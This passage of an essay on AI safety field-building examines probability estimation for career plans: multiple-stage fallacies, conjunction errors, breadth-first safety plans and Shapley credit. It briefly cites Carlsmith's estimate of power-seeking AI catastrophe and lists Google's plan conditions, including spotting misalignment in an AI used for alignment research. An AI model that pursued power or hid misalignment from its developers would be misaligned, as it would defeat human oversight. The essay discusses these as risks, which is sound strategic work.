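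Eliezer Yudkowsky also complained that people using this method forget that there may be several ways to reach a stage, and that they avoid very high probabilities. A motivated sceptic can therefore make anything look unlikely by listing more stages. A reviewer who never gives a link more than 0.8 can't give a ten-link plan more than about 11%. This affects field-building most because its chains are longer. If the reviewer sets every link 20% too low, the estimated probability of success is 41% of the true figure for a four-link plan and 17% for an eight-link plan.

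Yudkowsky called the approach "a doomed methodology" and advised people not to use it at all. As an example of how badly it can go, he cited Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that he had used conditional probabilities, though he agreed that it is hard to fully imagine how surprised you would be if the early stages really happened. He defended the method by pointing to conversion funnels, in which a business estimates the share of people who complete each step toward a sale. In his experience, this works much better than guessing the overall rate.

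Businesses can count how many people get through each step, though. MATS could count them from application to job, but nobody has such counts for the steps between a research result and a company's decision. So Kaufman's example supports multiplying probabilities for the early steps in the graduate's chain, but gives less support for doing so with the last ones.

It is sensible to estimate the total probability directly as well. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of six premises and got about a 5% chance of such a catastrophe by 2070. He knew about the fallacy, so he also tried a version with three premises and again got about 5%. He doubted this was much of a check, because he was used to thinking in terms of the six. He also pointed out that when a forecast has very few premises, it's easy to overlook conditions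 that all have to hold.

Carlsmith's employer later paid for superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, to go through the same premises. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* reports that their median answers multiply to about 0.2%, while their overall estimate was 1%. Some of the gap may come from multiplying medians, since the product of the medians can differ from the median of the individual products. Still, a fivefold difference between the estimates for two plans could change which one the graduate chooses.

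She can check the last links in her chain by asking the research group how many of its past 50 hires produced something that changed a decision. If two did, the chance is 4%, compared with the 1% she got by multiplying 0.1 by 0.1.

### Stories that feel likely

As Wildeford warned, detail can also make a plan look too good. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman ran an experiment with 115 participants, mostly professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The average estimate (geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension with the invasion. Both events together can't be more likely than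 the suspension alone, but the invasion gave people a reason to expect the suspension.

So the same detail can push an estimate in opposite directions. Estimates tend to be too low when people put a number on each step, and too high when they judge the whole story by how coherent it is. These errors don't reliably cancel out, because a field-builder who likes a plan will usually tell it as a story, and a critic will usually split it into stages.

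Tversky and Kahneman also noted that people judge a plan's success to be more probable than an equally likely failure, because success takes a series of likely steps, while failure can happen in many ways, each unlikely. The organiser has one story about how a retreat leads to a better safeguard. The plan could fail because of a hiring freeze, a dull speaker, a student who prefers medicine, or any of dozens of other small possibilities that nobody writes down.

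Their experiments also suggest a remedy. When they asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave a higher figure for the second group, which is impossible. When they instead asked other students how many of 100 men were in each group, and how many were over 55, only 11% made the mistake.

The graduate can do the same by imagining 1,000 people with her original plan. On her numbers, 700 learn the skill, research groups hire 140 of them, and 42 do better there than their replacements would have. About four produce a result that bears on a decision, and probably none of those results changes the decision. The calculation is the same as in her table, but imagining 1,000 people makes it much harder for her to picture herself as the one who succeeds.

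Yudkowsky's essay *Burdensome Details* warns that correcting yourself on one direct comparison doesn't fix the general tendency to find a story more likely when it has more detail. The unreasonably specific story is therefore risky if the graduate treats it as a forecast. She should use it to look for weak steps and then estimate the probabilities separately.

### Benefits outside the chain

Karnofsky's essay for GiveWell (2014) distinguishes two ways of making decisions. In sequence thinking, a person relies on a single model of the world, and in cluster thinking, they weigh several perspectives. Backchaining from one endpoint is sequence thinking. According to *My notes on sequence thinking vs cluster thinking*, a single missing or badly estimated number can make the conclusion of such thinking badly wrong. Karnofsky defends cluster thinking but tries to combine the two. He thinks sequence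 thinking is also important, and probably scarcer in the world as a whole.

If the graduate uses only one chain, she can overlook some benefits of the fellowship job. The job looked weak when she compared it with what the federal bill needed, but during a year there she might meet someone who wants to test DNA suppliers, or place a fellow at AISI. Neither would help pass the bill, so her chain doesn't include them.

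A defender could make the opposite mistake and justify the fellowship with claims that no outcome could count against, such as that it builds community, spreads good norms and raises the field's reputation. The defender could call the fellowship a success if the fellows got jobs, and still say it had built community if they didn't.

The fairest rule is probably to count a benefit once somebody has written down who would act differently because of it. The graduate can then add it to her total as another route. She can give every plan the same allowance for benefits that nobody can describe yet. The supplier job would bring unexpected contacts too, so these benefits mostly cancel out when she compares the plans. She should give a plan a larger allowance only if similar activities have a record of producing useful surprises.

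Adding up routes can also exaggerate the total chance of helping, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes. If the organiser lists ten separate ways a retreat might help and gives each a 3% chance, they add up to about 30%. If each really has a 0.5% chance, the total is about 5%. The exaggeration is hard to see because none of the ten estimates looks unreasonable.

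A claim that one activity is best for every purpose is also suspicious. In one essay on effective altruism, a man called Oliver thinks that giving money to the opera is the best way to help the arts. When a friend says she mainly cares about human welfare, he says the opera is best for that too. Similarly, a retreat designed to produce researchers is unlikely to also be the best way to influence Congress. The organiser can claim a smaller benefit from influencing Congress, but should compare it with what the same weekend spent with congressional aides would achieve.

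Backchaining can also add unnecessary steps, because you can keep asking what must happen before each one. Tan (2026), in *Notes*, calls these "fake prerequisites". He left an email asking about his plans after his PhD unanswered because it seemed he had to work out his whole future before replying. The graduate made the same mistake if she assumed that she had to finish the course before writing to the research group. To check whether a step is necessary, she can look for someone who reached the next step without it.

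### Plans with one endpoint

Even a well-estimated chain leads to only one endpoint, which may be impossible or useless. Dickens (2026), in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, calls a plan "depth-first" if it is a series of steps that each depend on some condition. If any condition is false, the whole plan fails.

His example is Google's safety plan from April 2025, which he considered the best from any leading AI company. He lists eight conditions for it to work:

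1. AI improves at a fairly predictable pace.
2. There is enough time to find safeguards after stronger abilities appear.
3. Somebody can tell which level of ability is dangerous.
4. Tests can reveal dangerous abilities.
5. Google can align the AI that it uses for alignment research, or spot misalignment easily, or manage without aligning it.
6. Google spends enough computing power on that research when it could do something more profitable.
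7. An AI good enough to solve alignment isn't already a threat to humanity's existence.
8. An AI short of superintelligence can solve alignment at all.

If each of the eight conditions had an independent 90% chance of holding, all eight would hold only 43% of the time. The objection to Silver's forecast applies here too. For example, if AI improves predictably, there is more likely to be time to find safeguards, so the true figure could be higher. Google might also recover from one failed condition by changing the plan.

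Dickens wants "breadth-first" plans instead. People would take three actions, each depending on a different condition, so that the plan succeeds even if two of the conditions fail. If each condition has a 30% chance of holding and they are independent, the chance that at least one holds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. But if all three actions also require companies to obey the law, and there is only a 50% chance that they will, the plan's chance of success falls to about 33%. A breadth-first plan should therefore be checked for conditions that all its actions share.

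Google's plan already has some breadth. The company first tries to prevent a model from pursuing the wrong goals, then to limit the harm if the model does so anyway. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* recommends that companies publish what they will do if a step in their main plan fails, and that governments require them to plan for a list of futures worked out by researchers, such as faster or slower progress. Dickens also suggests putting more effort into the routes most likely to have all their conditions met, and he thinks alternatives matter most at the very start of a plan.

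One reader suggested publishing stories about well-behaved AIs, hoping that models trained on them would imitate the characters. The reader didn't expect a large effect but liked the idea because it requires few resources and doesn't interfere with anything else. Another reader asked what a breadth-first plan could contain if an AI became vastly superhuman within hours and without warning. In that case, alternatives that begin after a warning would be useless, however many there were.

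If the graduate divides her week between a federal law, a treaty and a technical safeguard, she may not do enough on any of them to matter. The field has to cover most of the range of possible futures by having different people prepare for different ones. She therefore has a reason to prefer an endpoint that few others are working towards, if it would help in a future where the popular plans fail.

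She still doesn't have to depend on her endpoint as completely as Japan's navy depended on its decisive battle. Both laws on her list are useless against somebody who can make dangerous DNA without ordering it from a supplier. If she learned that this had become easy, she could probably still use her biosecurity knowledge and contacts to move to disease surveillance, though the cost figures would be much less useful.

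### Work that is hard to explain

Ranking plans by how clear their chains are favours work that is easy to describe. An engineer who builds a monitor can name the company that might install it. A mathematician who studies goal-directed systems may not be able to name a user, because nobody knows yet what the results will be. A funder comparing the two proposals will find fewer gaps in the engineer's, even if the mathematician's work would matter more.

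Institutions have the same problem. The people who built up AISI couldn't have predicted that Burnham would cite its letter. If their funding had depended on naming that event in advance, AISI might not have existed to write the letter.

A funder can check for this bias by asking whether the highest-ranked plans have the best expected results or only the shortest explanations. It could correct for the bias by accepting a different kind of chain for basic research. A mathematician should be able to say what question the work might answer and which later researchers would act differently if they knew the answer. The founders of an institution can list the kinds of decisions it would advise on and who would ask for the advice. The funder can then set aside a fixed share of its budget for this work and check every few years whether others use anything the researchers have learned.

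But a useless plan is hard to explain too. A LessWrong post that urges people to think harder about their work criticises "streetlighting", which means working on easy problems because progress on them is visible, like looking for lost keys under a street lamp. It adds that difficulty alone doesn't make a problem important. A mathematician who can't name one question their work might answer therefore deserves the same doubt as the retreat organiser.

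### Two people and one result

The test can also mislead people who depend on each other, because each applies it alone. Suppose a researcher and an operations manager at the DNA research group produce a study of screening costs worth 10 points. The study needs the researcher to do the research and the manager to raise the money and sign the contracts, so it wouldn't exist if either had stayed away. Each can truthfully claim a counterfactual impact of 10 points, so their claims add up to 20 points for a study worth 10.

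Suppose two researchers work on the study and either could have finished it alone. If one of them had stayed away, the study would still exist, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero, even though together they produced something worth 10 points.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides the credit so that the shares add up to the total. It averages what each person adds across every order in which they could have joined. For the researcher and the manager, whoever joins second adds all 10 points. Each comes second in half of the orders, so each gets 5 points. With the two researchers, whoever joins first adds all 10, so each gets 5 again.

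This is a fair way for two funders to share credit, and it would stop the organisations in Shah's story about Alice from each claiming full credit for her. But it's a poor guide to whether one person should leave, because if the manager quits and nobody can fill the post, the study loses all 10 points.

Counterfactual impact can also mislead when both people decide at once. Suppose the researcher and the manager each have another offer, worth 6 points. Each compares 6 with 10 and stays, so together they produce 10 points instead of the 12 they could have produced by both leaving. The two interchangeable researchers can make the opposite mistake. Each sees an impact of zero, both take other jobs worth 1 point, and the group loses a study worth 10. They can avoid this by telling each other what they intend to do.

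Support jobs often look weak for a similar reason. If five equally good people apply to be the operations manager, whoever gets the job adds very little compared with the next applicant, even though the group can't function without a manager. But if all five withdraw for that reason, the group has no manager. An applicant should therefore ask both how many others could fill the post and what would stop if it stayed empty. At an employer like IAPS, where few applicants qualify, a good applicant may have a large impact by either measure.

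### Time spent on strategy

All this checking takes time, and the LessWrong post about streetlighting argues that people in AI safety, its authors included, do too little of it. The post says newcomers rush into research and fellowships without understanding the problem, then copy whatever is popular at places like Redwood or Anthropic. It also raises the concern, as Wildeford does, that too many people try to multiply the work of others. A reader doubted that last point and guessed that far more people work on technical alignment directly. Findings from IAPS and Kairos fit that guess.

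One commenter, who had followed the post's main advice before it was written, thought that people can easily overdo it. While getting into safety research, this person spent a lot of time on high-level strategy and ended up stressed, confused and demotivated. It was hard to get excited about any project while constantly wondering whether it would turn out to be useless or even harmful. The commenter may be a better researcher as a result, but thought the field should have room for people who leave strategy to others.

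Someone who helps run a course on AI strategy agreed that this is a drawback, but said more people still need good strategic judgement because the field is young and a few people produce most of the impact. Another participant said it made sense to trust writers like Karnofsky, who had thought about the questions longer and better. The answer was that people who adopt someone else's opinion don't get the reasoning behind it, so they can't tell when new evidence should change it. For example, if the graduate had adopted the view that research fellowships are the best route, she wouldn't know whether a shortage of operations staff was a reason to reconsider.

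People also skip this work for ordinary reasons. According to one commenter, MATS tried a strategy curriculum, but its fellows wanted to do the research they had come for. Others mentioned that funders often decide which projects go ahead, and that "I thought hard for 100 hours" doesn't improve a CV. A newcomer may also need to join a project before they know enough to judge one.

A hundred hours is about 5% of a working year. Spending it is worthwhile if it helps the graduate find a plan three times as good, as the supplier job appeared to be. A second hundred hours would be worthwhile only if they improved her choice again, and by then she would mostly be adjusting numbers she made up. She could give herself two weeks, choose the best plan she has, and review it in six months, or sooner if something important changes.
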